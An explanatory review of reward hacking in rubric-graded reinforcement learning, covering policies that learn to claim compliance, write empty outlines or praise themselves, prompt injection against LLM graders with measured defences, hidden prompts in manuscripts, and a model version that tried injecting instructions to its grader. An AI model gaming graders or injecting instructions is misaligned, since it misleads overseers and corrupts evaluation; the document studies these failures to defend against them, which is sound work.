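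*OPD Before RL* (Wang et al., October 2026) provides the most detailed case. It compares two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning, using small Qwen2.5 models trained on about 29,000 scientific and technical questions, with Qwen3-32B as the grader.

One was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. A larger model, the teacher, read each question and its rubric and wrote answers designed to score well. The smaller model, the student, then learned to reproduce those answers without seeing the rubric.

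The other was on-policy distillation. The student writes a response, and at each point in the text the teacher, which is given the rubric, calculates how likely each possible next word is. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The method is called "on-policy" because the model being trained writes the text, rather than copying a complete answer from the teacher.

Wang and colleagues then trained both models with reinforcement learning, using the rubric score as the reward. After 600 steps, they searched the responses for phrases that mentioned the rubric or described the response as correct, well structured or long enough. They had Qwen3-32B regrade the responses with such phrases, this time with an instruction not to give credit for claims alone.

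| Preparation | Responses flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

One question required deriving a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each arrangement of a physical system, and its partition function, the sum that makes those probabilities add up to 1. The arrangements had to satisfy a minimum separation. According to its own text, the fine-tuned model's response presented a count of the arrangements, then the partition function, and then derived the distribution. The text also described the response as factual and clearly labelled, and included the sentence "The response meets the rubric criteria." Qwen3-32B gave the response a perfect score of 1.000, although the published excerpt contains no equation.

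The response also claimed to be at least 7,000 words long. This was almost certainly false, because 7,000 English words come to roughly 9,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the grader's default limit was 8,192 tokens.

The distilled model wrote out the partition function as a sum, restricted the sum to arrangements with the required separation, and gave a formula for the probabilities. It scored 0.648. That may be fair, since it stated formulas without deriving them, but it makes the other response's full marks look even harder to justify.

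By this stage the grader was also of little use for training the fine-tuned model. In 41.2% of prompt groups, it gave all eight responses full credit, so only other parts of the reward, such as a penalty for excessive length, could distinguish them.

### How far to trust the regraded scores

The regrading is better evidence of missing content than a flagged phrase is, because a response can mention a derivation and also contain it. The researchers flagged 3,082 of the fine-tuned model's 4,096 responses, and the fall in the overall average implies that flagged responses lost an average of about 0.57 points out of 1. A loss that large is hard to explain unless much of the original credit was undeserved.

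The 0.404 score still comes from a model rather than a human check. A grader told to distrust claims may also reject criteria that a response meets. Regrading a sample of unflagged responses with the same prompt would have shown how often this happened, but those responses kept their original scores.

This also makes the distilled model's result less informative than it looks. Scores run from 0 to 1 and only 1.7% of its responses were regraded, so its average could not have fallen by more than 0.017. If the distilled model had learned to make claims in words not on the researchers' list, this test would have missed them.

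### Where the claims may have come from

Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem starts with the teacher, whose prompt contained the rubric and an instruction to maximise the score. The prompt also told the teacher not to mention the rubric or scoring, but an answer written to satisfy a list of criteria may still include assurances that it does so, alongside real content. The student learns to reproduce both. During reinforcement learning, the grader wrongly treats some of the assurances as evidence, and training makes them more frequent. Once a claim receives full credit, the model gets no extra reward for supplying the content, which is harder.

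The researchers present this only as a possibility. The last step has the most support. The flagged phrases became more common as training went on, and in a separate controlled experiment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a policy learned to praise itself when the reward included a bonus for self-praise. The first step has weaker support. It fits the contrast with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher also saw the rubric but never wrote an answer for the student to copy.

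In a second run, the teacher's prompt asked for a complete answer based on the rubric and no longer mentioned maximising a score. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the student increasingly produced outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote a list of instructions to provide a quantitative example, discuss performance and give a clear final answer. Qwen3-32B gave this list all 30 available points.

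By step 896, 42.6% of the responses had at least five bullet points that began with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide". Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Legitimate step-by-step advice can also fit this pattern, so not all of these responses were empty outlines, but the drop in the score suggests that many were.

An outline, like a compliance claim, names the required content without supplying it. It differs from a claim because it doesn't assert that the content is there, and from an injected instruction because it tells the reader what to write, not the grader what to decide. Removing the instruction to maximise the score therefore didn't solve the problem. As long as a grader accepts a mention of the content in place of the content itself, training is likely to produce responses that only mention it.

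The original grading prompt may have made it easier for the grader to accept a response's claims, because it covered the whole rubric in one call and asked only for true-or-false verdicts, so the grader never had to point to the derivation it was crediting. But the regrading prompt both warned against accepting claims and required quotations, so the experiment can't show which change lowered the scores.

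### Making the grader quote its evidence

When Qwen3-32B regraded the responses, it had to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. The researchers checked the quotations and removed the credit if the text was missing from the response, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one.

Checking the quotations had little effect on the scores. For the fine-tuned model, the new prompt lowered the average score from 0.830 to 0.422, and the quotation check lowered it further to 0.404. More than 95% of the correction therefore came from the grader's revised verdicts. Having to find a quotation may have influenced those verdicts, but a developer who only added a quotation check to a grader that otherwise accepts responses' claims too readily shouldn't expect the same result.

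For their main comparison of training methods, Wang and colleagues used a more elaborate version in which GPT-4o-mini graded every response, not only the flagged ones. For each criterion, the grader gives the verdict an ordinary grader would give and a second verdict that excludes credit based only on shortcuts, such as unsupported claims, unexecuted plans, copied criterion wording and padding. The response's lines are numbered, and the grader cites the line it quotes from. A script accepts a quotation only if it matches that line exactly, including capitals and punctuation.

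The prompt also includes rules to keep the grader from overcorrecting and marking down good answers. If a response praises itself, the grader must still credit real evidence elsewhere in the response, and it must not treat headings, summaries or ordinary mistakes as shortcuts. It can withdraw credit from a positive criterion only if it is highly confident that the response clearly substitutes surface compliance for content.

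On held-out science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.815 under this procedure after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 0.829 after distillation and reinforcement learning. This gap is far smaller than the one between 0.404 and 0.889. The two sets of figures involve different graders and questions, and may come from different points in training, so they don't contradict each other, but they leave it unclear how much worse the fine-tuned model was. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini grades science answers leniently, and the requirement of high confidence may let many doubtful claims through.

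### What a quotation cannot settle

A quotation shows that certain words appear in a response, not that they are true. If the Boltzmann response had included a wrong partition function, the grader could have quoted it exactly and the script would have accepted the quotation. The grader would still need its own knowledge or a reference answer to judge the physics.

A grader can also quote a compliance claim as evidence. The words "the final Boltzmann distribution is derived" appear in the response, so they would pass an exact-match test. The script catches only invented quotations, so the grader has to recognise when a real quotation is just a claim. This may be why the checks removed so little credit after Qwen3-32B had already changed its verdicts.

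A grader cannot quote a passage to prove that something is missing from a response. The only evidence that a response "does not recommend antibiotics for a cold" is the entire response. The same is true of many negative criteria, including the one in the HealthBench example about failing to advise professional help. A quotation can settle these criteria only when the advice is present.

Overall qualities such as a suitable tone or a logical structure raise a similar difficulty. The GPT-4o-mini prompt exempts them from the need for a quotation and has the grader label the evidence "whole response" instead. The exemption is necessary, but it leaves the grader's verdict on these criteria unchecked. A claim in the response that it is well organised may therefore still influence the verdict on its organisation.

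Quoting evidence is most useful for criteria that require specific content, such as a formula, a warning or a recommended dose. It also helps human reviewers, because checking one quoted line takes much less time than reading the whole response.

### Penalising the claim itself

In 2025, two groups reported responses that claimed to meet the criteria, and both penalised this self-evaluation directly. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early in the experiments, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the grader into giving high rewards.

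The researchers first countered this by training a better grader. The original, an unmodified Llama 4 Maverick, had an F1 score of 0.515 against human verdicts. They fine-tuned it on experts' verdicts and written reasons, then used reinforcement learning to reward agreement with the experts. This raised the score to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.

They also added two criteria to every rubric. The response had to be clean, without oddities such as very verbose self-evaluation, and complete, with its last sentence not cut off. In their training runs, a response earned a reward only if the grader accepted every criterion, including these two.

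He and colleagues illustrate the effect with a request for five number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without the added criteria, the model followed each joke with a note in brackets listing the requirements it met. It then assured the teacher that the set complied, revised one joke and printed the set again. With the added criteria, it wrote only the five jokes. Most of the notes were accurate, but even accurate claims can spoil a response that someone wants to use.

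In another example, training against a fine-tuned grader removed a false claim but did not make the response meet the criteria. The prompt asked for a party invitation in the voice of a dragon, with only five exclamation marks. The model trained against the unmodified grader wrote that it had used five, next to a list that contained eight, and then rewrote the invitation repeatedly. The model trained against the fine-tuned grader added no commentary, but its invitation contained ten exclamation marks.

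He et al. report that the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they give examples, not rates, as support. The new criterion is also worded to target very verbose self-evaluation, so it doesn't cover a single sentence saying that the derivation is complete.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on creative and emotional writing, among other tasks, and examined suspiciously high-reward responses from early runs. Based on the patterns they found, they wrote a filter that gave a score of zero to any response that began by praising the user's question or contained praise of itself, whatever its other merits.

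The filter's instructions give examples of self-praise, such as a note that calls the response comprehensive or well structured. Huang and colleagues say the filter prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but they don't report how often its judgments were correct. Because the filter depends on words of praise, it could miss a plain claim such as "all six steps are derived above".

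Giving zero to any response that claims to meet the criteria or praises the question makes more sense in training than in a benchmark. During training, the penalty teaches the model to stop adding these remarks, and losing a few good responses does little harm. In a medical benchmark, the same rule would give zero to a safe and accurate reply that began by telling the patient they had asked a good question. A benchmark measures quality more fairly if the grader ignores such remarks and checks whether the response contains what the criteria require.

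### Running code for countable criteria

A program can check some claims without any judgement, for example by counting the exclamation marks in an invitation or the words in a supposedly 7,000-word derivation. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a grader with 4 billion parameters that decides for each criterion whether to run code. It uses code to check criteria such as length, forbidden words and format, and its own reading to judge criteria such as relevance. Its instructions are to mark a mandatory requirement as failed if there is insufficient evidence that the response meets it.

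About 59% of the grading examples Liu and Wang used to train their grader included a program, which suggests roughly how many tasks contain something countable. Their rubrics came mostly from general and instruction-following prompts, so the share would probably be lower for medical advice.

Liu and Wang also found compliance claims in a policy trained with a grader that compares two responses using a rubric. They used the grader that best predicted human preferences among those of this kind they tested. The policy did worse on IFEval, which is scored by a program, than the model had before training. A grader's accuracy at choosing between existing responses is therefore weak evidence that it won't reward such claims when used to train a policy.

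## How text addressed to the grader can change its verdicts

An injected instruction is text telling the grader to give a certain verdict or score, and a grader that follows it is no longer assessing the answer. Unlike a compliance claim, the instruction need not include any claim about the answer.

### One stream of text

A grader receives everything in a grading call, including its instructions and the response, as a single sequence of text. An ordinary program can store commands and data separately, but a language model can rely only on its training to distinguish the text it should obey from the text it should assess.

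Developers can label the parts of a prompt by role. A system message holds the developer's rules, a user message holds a request, and a tool result holds material from outside, such as a web page. OpenAI's published specification ranks them in that order and gives tool results no authority. But models have to learn this ranking, and they can fail to follow it. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) cites an experiment by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), which found that models infer who is speaking mainly from the style of a text. When user-style text was labelled as a tool result, the models' internal activity still represented it mostly as a user's.

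Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems*, measured attention in a small grader, Qwen3-4B. Attention is roughly the weight a model gives to each part of the text it has read. An injected instruction received more attention than the rubric.

A grader can't ignore every instruction in a response, because good answers often contain them. For example, a medical reply may tell the patient to see a doctor today, and the grader has to read that sentence to decide whether the reply meets a criterion about urgent care.

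### The same passage in every call

When a grader judges each criterion in a separate call, it reads the injected instruction in every call. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 10% of unmet criteria and a response fails five. If the errors were independent, the grader would accept all five about once in 100,000 such responses. But an instruction that works in one call will probably work in the others, so the grader can wrongly accept all five.

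The total score doesn't show which verdicts changed. In the four-criterion example from the first section, a grader that returned "met" for every criterion would give (5 + 3 + 2 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.60, an unremarkable score. The separate verdicts would look odder, because according to them the response met every requirement and also committed the fault. Developers who keep the verdicts can search for patterns like this.

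*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, January 2026) found that an injected instruction raised GPT-4.1's total score for all 100 Estonian essays tested, by an average of 6.4 points out of 27. GPT-4.1 graded each of the nine rubric categories in a separate call, but this gave no reliable protection. The prompt contained no warning about injected instructions. GPT-4.1 normally gave essays from this year group about 17.8 points, which left about 9.2 to gain, so the instruction added roughly 70% of the points available. Some category scores therefore stayed below the maximum, but they can't be identified from the total.

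### How exposed current graders are

Li and colleagues tested five graders in June 2026 on 100 student answers to each of 30 questions. Injected instructions raised the score in 56.9% of cases on average. The researchers counted any rise as a success, so this figure probably includes some ordinary variation between gradings.

Larger models seem to resist injected instructions better. In April 2026, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues reported about 40,000 gradings of student and research papers on five criteria in *This is an Excellent Paper*. Simple injected instructions raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and by nearly 20 points for GPT-4o mini. Gemini 3 Pro was the least robust of the three larger models, and its scores rose by more than 10 points on the longer papers under some conditions. Developers who choose a cheap grader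 for training, as Gunjal and colleagues did with GPT-4o mini, may be choosing one that injected instructions can easily sway.

No published study appears to have tested injected instructions against expert-written, weighted rubrics like HealthBench's. Karjus and colleagues used the official Estonian rubric but left out its weights and used scores from 0 to 3. Li and colleagues' graders gave each answer a single score and had a reference answer for comparison. On a weighted rubric, the damage would depend on which criteria the grader misjudged, since one wrong verdict on a 10-point criterion matters more than several on minor ones.

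### Marking the response as data

An obvious defence is to tell the grader where the response begins and ends, and that everything in between is material to assess. In May 2026, Gros and Gleave tested a stricter version that put the response in a tool result, the role with the least authority. They expected this to make graders safer.

The experiments used three tasks: marking a maths answer correct or incorrect, rating a response from 1 to 10, and choosing the better of two responses. An automated search looked for injected text that worked against each version of the prompt, so each defence faced attacks designed for it. The table covers the correct-or-incorrect task, which is closest to a met-or-not-met verdict. It shows how often graders marked a submission correct when it contained no solution.

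| Grader | Ordinary prompt | Ordinary prompt with warning | Tool result | Tool result with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 2% | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75% | 65% | 97% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 36% | 91% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 52% | 91% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26% | 34% | 53% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 52% | 36% | 80% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91% | 81% | 100% | 99% |

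When graders were given no warning, moving the response into a tool result made all of them easier to fool. Across all three tasks, graders did clearly worse with the tool result in 29 of 60 comparisons and clearly better in one. Gros and Gleave suggest that models learn in training to treat tool results as a source of truth, because a search result or a program's output is usually more reliable than a user's memory. Graders may therefore give more weight to a false statement in a response when it appears in a tool result.

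Results varied a lot between searches, so small differences in the table mean little. Most of the graders also ran without extended reasoning. When Gros and Gleave replayed the same injected texts to GPT-5.4-mini at medium reasoning effort, its failure rate with the tool result dropped from 97% to 27%. A new search against the reasoning version might have found texts that worked better.

The correct-or-incorrect task was the easiest to attack overall, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse on ratings. Most graders that chose between two responses failed less than 10% of the time with an ordinary prompt. In that task, the attacker didn't know which position its response would occupy, which limits what a fixed instruction can achieve, and criterion grading doesn't have this protection.

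The script that reads the grader's output also needs care. On the rating task, the standard script recorded the first score it found, even when that was a score the grader had repeated from the response before giving its own. Reading the last score instead often lowered the failure rate considerably.

### Warnings in the grading prompt

Graders can be warned that the response is untrusted and may contain text meant to influence the verdict. This warning almost eliminated GPT-5.4's failures on the maths task, as long as the response stayed in the user message, but had a much weaker effect elsewhere. Over all tasks and both ways of presenting the response, it clearly helped in 7 of 42 comparisons and clearly hurt in 3.

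Li and colleagues tested four sets of defensive wording in June 2026. The first marked the student's answer with delimiters and told the grader in advance to treat the contents as untrusted. The second came after the answer, listed common kinds of manipulation and told the grader to disregard them. The third, also after the answer, restated that only the official rubric counted. The fourth combined the other three.

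Warnings lowered the average success rate of injected instructions from 57% to about 44%. The instructions succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 16%, but even with a warning, 40% of the longest injected texts raised its scores. Warnings barely helped Llama-3.1-8B against hand-written instructions, which raised the scores of all answers when there was no warning and 95% when there was one.

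Placing the warning before the response may work better than placing it after. In Qwen3-4B, a warning placed before the response cut attention to a hand-written injected instruction by 54.5%, while two warnings placed after it cut attention by about 28% and 32%. This result covers only one small model and one kind of injected text, and less attention to the injection doesn't guarantee a correct grade.

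Adding warnings changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1% on average, so there is little reason to leave them out, even though they aren't enough on their own.

### Screening submissions before grading

A separate model can read each submission first and hold back anything that looks like an injected instruction. Li and colleagues tried several such models, and the table gives results for the best two: PIGuard, built to detect injected instructions, and OSS-Guard, which follows a written policy. "Caught" is the share of injected answers that the model flagged, and "correct flags" is the share of flagged answers that were in fact injected.

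| Injected text | PIGuard: caught | PIGuard: correct flags | OSS-Guard: caught | OSS-Guard: correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 93.9% | 99.6% | 95.8% | 98.3% |
| Written by a model | 88.0% | 99.5% | 6.5% | 73.9% |
| Longest type | 78.1% | 98.5% | 3.3% | 37.2% |

OSS-Guard was excellent at detecting familiar hand-written instructions but nearly useless on the other two types, so a developer who tested it only on well-known examples would badly overestimate how well it works. Llama-Guard, a general safety filter, flagged nothing in almost every test.

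PIGuard's average also hides its weaker performance on essays. It caught all, or very nearly all, of the hand-written instructions in the short answers on science and artificial intelligence, but only about 75% of those in essays. The responses that developers grade with rubrics are often long, so the essay figure may be the better guide to how it performs in practice.

Screening protected the graders much better than warnings did. The next table shows how often injected instructions still raised the score, averaged over the three types of text.

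| Grader | Warning in the prompt | PIGuard screening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 56% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 12% |

The screening figures assume that every flagged answer gets the score it would have received without the injected text. In practice, someone would have to remove that text and grade the answer again. The study also doesn't explain why hand-written instructions still raised Gemini 3 Flash's scores 22% of the time when PIGuard missed only about 6% of those instructions.

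### Honest answers flagged by mistake

Li and colleagues don't report what share of honest answers PIGuard flagged, but their other figures imply about 0.4% on the tests with hand-written instructions. This looked negligible in the study because half the answers in those tests contained injected text.

Real submissions are mostly honest. If 100 out of 10,000 answers contained injected instructions, PIGuard would catch about 94 of them and also flag about 40 honest answers, so roughly three in ten flags would be wrong. If only 10 answers contained injected instructions, about four in five flags would be wrong, and giving every flagged answer a zero would punish more honest students than dishonest ones.

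The error rate could be higher for other kinds of response, such as medical and legal advice, which tell the reader what to do far more often than student answers to science questions. Before using a screen on a benchmark, a developer should measure how often the screen wrongly flags ordinary responses from that benchmark.

### Checking explanations and reviewing flagged cases

A grader's explanation may show that the grader followed an injected instruction. Li and colleagues noticed this in successful attacks and added a second screen that checked the explanations, but they don't report its results separately. This method also can't work when a grader returns only true or false, as Qwen3-32B did in the training runs on science questions.

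Even a grader's full explanation may not mention injected text, so the lack of a mention is no evidence that a response contains none. In Wanjura and colleagues' tests, explanations from the three stronger model families mentioned the injected text in only 1.4% of trials. GPT-4o mini's explanations never mentioned it, although its scores rose the most.

Flagged cases need human review because some are false alarms. In the example with 100 injected answers, a person would read about 134 submissions instead of 10,000. Karjus and colleagues expect that human oversight would catch injected instructions in exams, but neither they nor Li and colleagues tested it. Reviewers would see only the flagged cases. They would also need the exact text that the grader received, since a writer can make words invisible on the page.

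*Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) proposes grading each answer twice, once against the correct reference answer and once against a deliberately false one. An honest answer shouldn't pass both times, so the system flags any that does. This check doesn't depend on recognising suspicious wording.

A rubric could similarly include a decoy criterion that no sensible response to the question would meet. A "met" verdict on the decoy would be a reason to inspect the other verdicts. This adaptation is untested, and a lenient grader might accept the decoy by mistake.

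### Hidden instructions in research manuscripts

The best-documented real case comes from academic peer review. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examined 18 such manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv. The true number may be higher, because authors could have removed the instructions before making a paper public.

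The paper classes the practice as questionable research conduct, though it allows that some authors may have copied the text naively. It rejects the defence that the instructions were traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Teachers set such traps for students, but a trap only has to leave a recognisable trace in the review, and these instructions consistently favoured the authors.

Conferences have since adopted rules on AI in reviewing, controls on submissions and tools for detecting manipulation, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The survey cites policies from ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2026, two of the largest machine learning conferences. It found much less evidence on how authors have adapted, so it's unclear whether the rules have reduced the practice. Authors still have an incentive to try it, because some conferences now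 use AI reviews officially, as AAAI did in a large pilot for its 2026 meeting.

### Models that addressed a grader unprompted

Like students and authors, a model can try to influence its grader, even when no one has asked it to. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners, describes an earlier version working on a coding task. The coding model knew that another language model would decide whether to accept its work. After several rejections, some for valid reasons and some because of a fault in the test software, it tried a simple injected instruction. In its reasoning, it identified the attempt as prompt injection, the usual name for this kind of attack.

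Anthropic found fewer than ten such instances during early internal use, and its automated monitoring found none in the final model. The company thinks this particular attempt would be very unlikely to fool most language models, and that the circumstances were unusual.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that the models reasoned about being graded at significant rates, sometimes without putting it into words. Such reasoning could help a model learn what a grader rewards, though it is different from giving the grader instructions.

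## What happens when a model is trained against a faulty grader

Training reinforces any response that earns a higher reward, even if the reward came from a grading mistake, so a model can learn to exploit its grader without reasoning about grading. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward keeps rising but the quality it is supposed to measure does not. Whether this happens depends more on which responses benefit from the grader's errors than on how many errors it makes.

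### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

GRPO, the training method described in the first section, gives each response an advantage. This number determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Subtracting the group's mean reward removes any amount that a grader adds to every reward in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, removes the effect of a grader multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Dr. GRPO, a variant covered in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, leaves out the division. If a grader compresses its scale, the training steps are then smaller, but training still favors the same responses.

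If a grader's error rates are the same for every response in the group, the earlier formula for the observed pass rate multiplies every true pass rate by one constant and adds a second, so the grader's leniency cancels on average.

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and responses 1 to 4 to the same prompt meet 2, 4, 6 and 8 of them, respectively. Grader A wrongly accepts half of the unmet criteria in every response. Grader B grades responses 2, 3 and 4 correctly. But response 1 ends with a claim that it covers every point, and Grader B wrongly accepts seven of its eight unmet criteria.

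| Response | Truly met | Correct advantage | Credited by A | Advantage under A | Credited by B | Advantage under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.34 | 6 | −1.34 | 9 | +1.17 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.45 | 7 | −0.45 | 4 | −1.43 |
| 3 | 6 | +0.45 | 8 | +0.45 | 6 | −0.39 |
| 4 | 8 | +1.34 | 9 | +1.34 | 8 | +0.65 |

Grader A gets 10 of the 40 verdicts wrong but trains the policy exactly as a perfect grader would. Grader B gets only 7 wrong, but training with it encourages the worst response most strongly and discourages response 3, which meets three times as many criteria as the worst one.

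Real graders never accept exactly half of every response's unmet criteria, so some responses get more undeserved credit than others by chance. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this case mathematically. If the errors are random, training still improves the model as long as the grader accepts met criteria more often than unmet ones, and the errors mainly slow training down. Differences in leniency between prompts matter less than one might expect, because GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt.

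*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the distinction by training two small models to add and subtract decimals. A program graded their answers against the correct ones, and the researchers introduced specific errors into its verdicts. Random errors delayed learning but barely affected the final result. Rejecting correct answers that used a certain mathematical format had the same effect, because the models stopped using the format and carried on learning.

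The grading program did lasting damage when it wrongly accepted a recognisable kind of answer. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to include it and stopped improving too early. When the trigger was "python", they learned to write imitation code with made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. In another test, a program that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides caused only a plateau, despite making more errors. These programs only judged arithmetic answers right or wrong, but a rubric grader makes the same kind of error when it accepts a response's claim that it meets a criterion.

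A model grader can do similar damage without anyone adding errors to it. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write programs, with other language models judging whether the code was correct. When the grader had 4 billion parameters, the scores it gave kept rising while Qwen3 8B's results on real tests got worse. Qwen3 8B's best test score with that grader was 0.704, compared with 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.900 when the tests supplied the reward. The paper reports one run for each grader and doesn't identify what Qwen3 8B exploited.

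### Training with GPT-4o-mini and with GPT-OSS-120B

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the closest equivalent experiment with rubrics in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, on 12,519 medical or 19,806 science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 steps, they had the model answer 300 held-out prompts and compared the training grader's verdicts on its answers with those of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

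Their main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training grader accepts now but rejected 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference models reject) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
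| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two-thirds of the new credit was undeserved according to all three reference models. Most of this undeserved credit went to the partial, implied and loosely related answers described earlier.

The 65% is the share of new credit that was undeserved, so it excludes criteria that the policy had met for some time. The rate could also rise without the policy getting better at fooling the grader, because once a policy meets most of the criteria it can meet, new credit is more likely to be a mistake.

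Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they leave a criterion out of the count if any of the three reference models accepts it. That follows only if the models are right when they all reject. Compared with human experts, the models' unanimous rejections had a macro-F1 of about 0.80, no better than a single model's verdicts, so experts would have accepted some of the criteria that were counted.

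Training against the weak grader still improved the policy. In medicine, the score from the reference models rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's own score did not show this decline. The researchers also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
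|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of what it had gained. (The paper reports 25%, but its scores give 19%.) At step 450 it was 3.9 points out of 100 behind the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. Its decline from its own peak accounted for only 1.5 of those points, and the rest was improvement it never made. The true decline could be bigger, because GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as both training graders and may share some of their leniency.

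Using a larger policy didn't reduce exploitation. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B reached higher reference scores than the 7-billion-parameter model, but the exploitation rate began near 39% and rose by about 25 points for all three. Each result comes from a single training run, so the finer details could change in a repeat.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

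Tracking exploitation this way requires three expensive models to grade every test response. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sample ten responses to each of 300 questions. Then they calculate how probable the policy considers each response when it can see the rubric and when it can't:

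gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative, because a model assigns a lower probability to a response written to fit a rubric when it isn't given that rubric. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being given them. If the gap stops moving while the grader's scores keep rising, the policy is probably learning something other than how to meet those criteria.

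The method depends on the policy giving much better answers when it can see the rubric. Before training, the reference models already gave the medical policy 75% of the available points with the rubric in its prompt and 25% without it. The researchers checked that the answers written with the rubric stayed good throughout training, because a decline in those answers could also have closed the gap.

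In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the point where the reference score peaked. The training grader's score was always highest at or near the end, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. The two measures also had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, but this is weaker evidence because any two quantities that rise through most of training will correlate.

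In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, the final model's reference score was at most 0.13% below that of the best available checkpoint when chosen by the gap, and between 0.45% and 1.81% below when chosen by the training grader's score. Stopping in time therefore made little difference in these runs, though it would matter more where the later decline is steeper. The gap also can't reveal faults that the rubric doesn't cover, because a policy that follows an incomplete rubric perfectly would look ideal.

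### Adding a known bias on purpose

In an ordinary training run it is hard to tell which of a grader's weaknesses the policy has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues, who ran the self-praise experiment mentioned earlier, built a test environment called CHERRL to avoid this problem. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B grades the response against the rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another copy checks only for a chosen surface feature, and its presence adds a bonus:

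reward = rubric grade + 0.5 if the feature is present

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. On each, they tested a bonus for four separate features: particular words, a warm closing tone, self-praise and a fixed layout. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. It didn't do so within the normal length of training for a warm tone on VerInstruct or a fixed layout on HealthBench. They suggest that these features were too rare in those tasks for the model to learn to exploit the bonus.

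The table shows when exploitation began in the other six and how strongly each feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in responses with a rubric grade above 0.5 than in the rest.

| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
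| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

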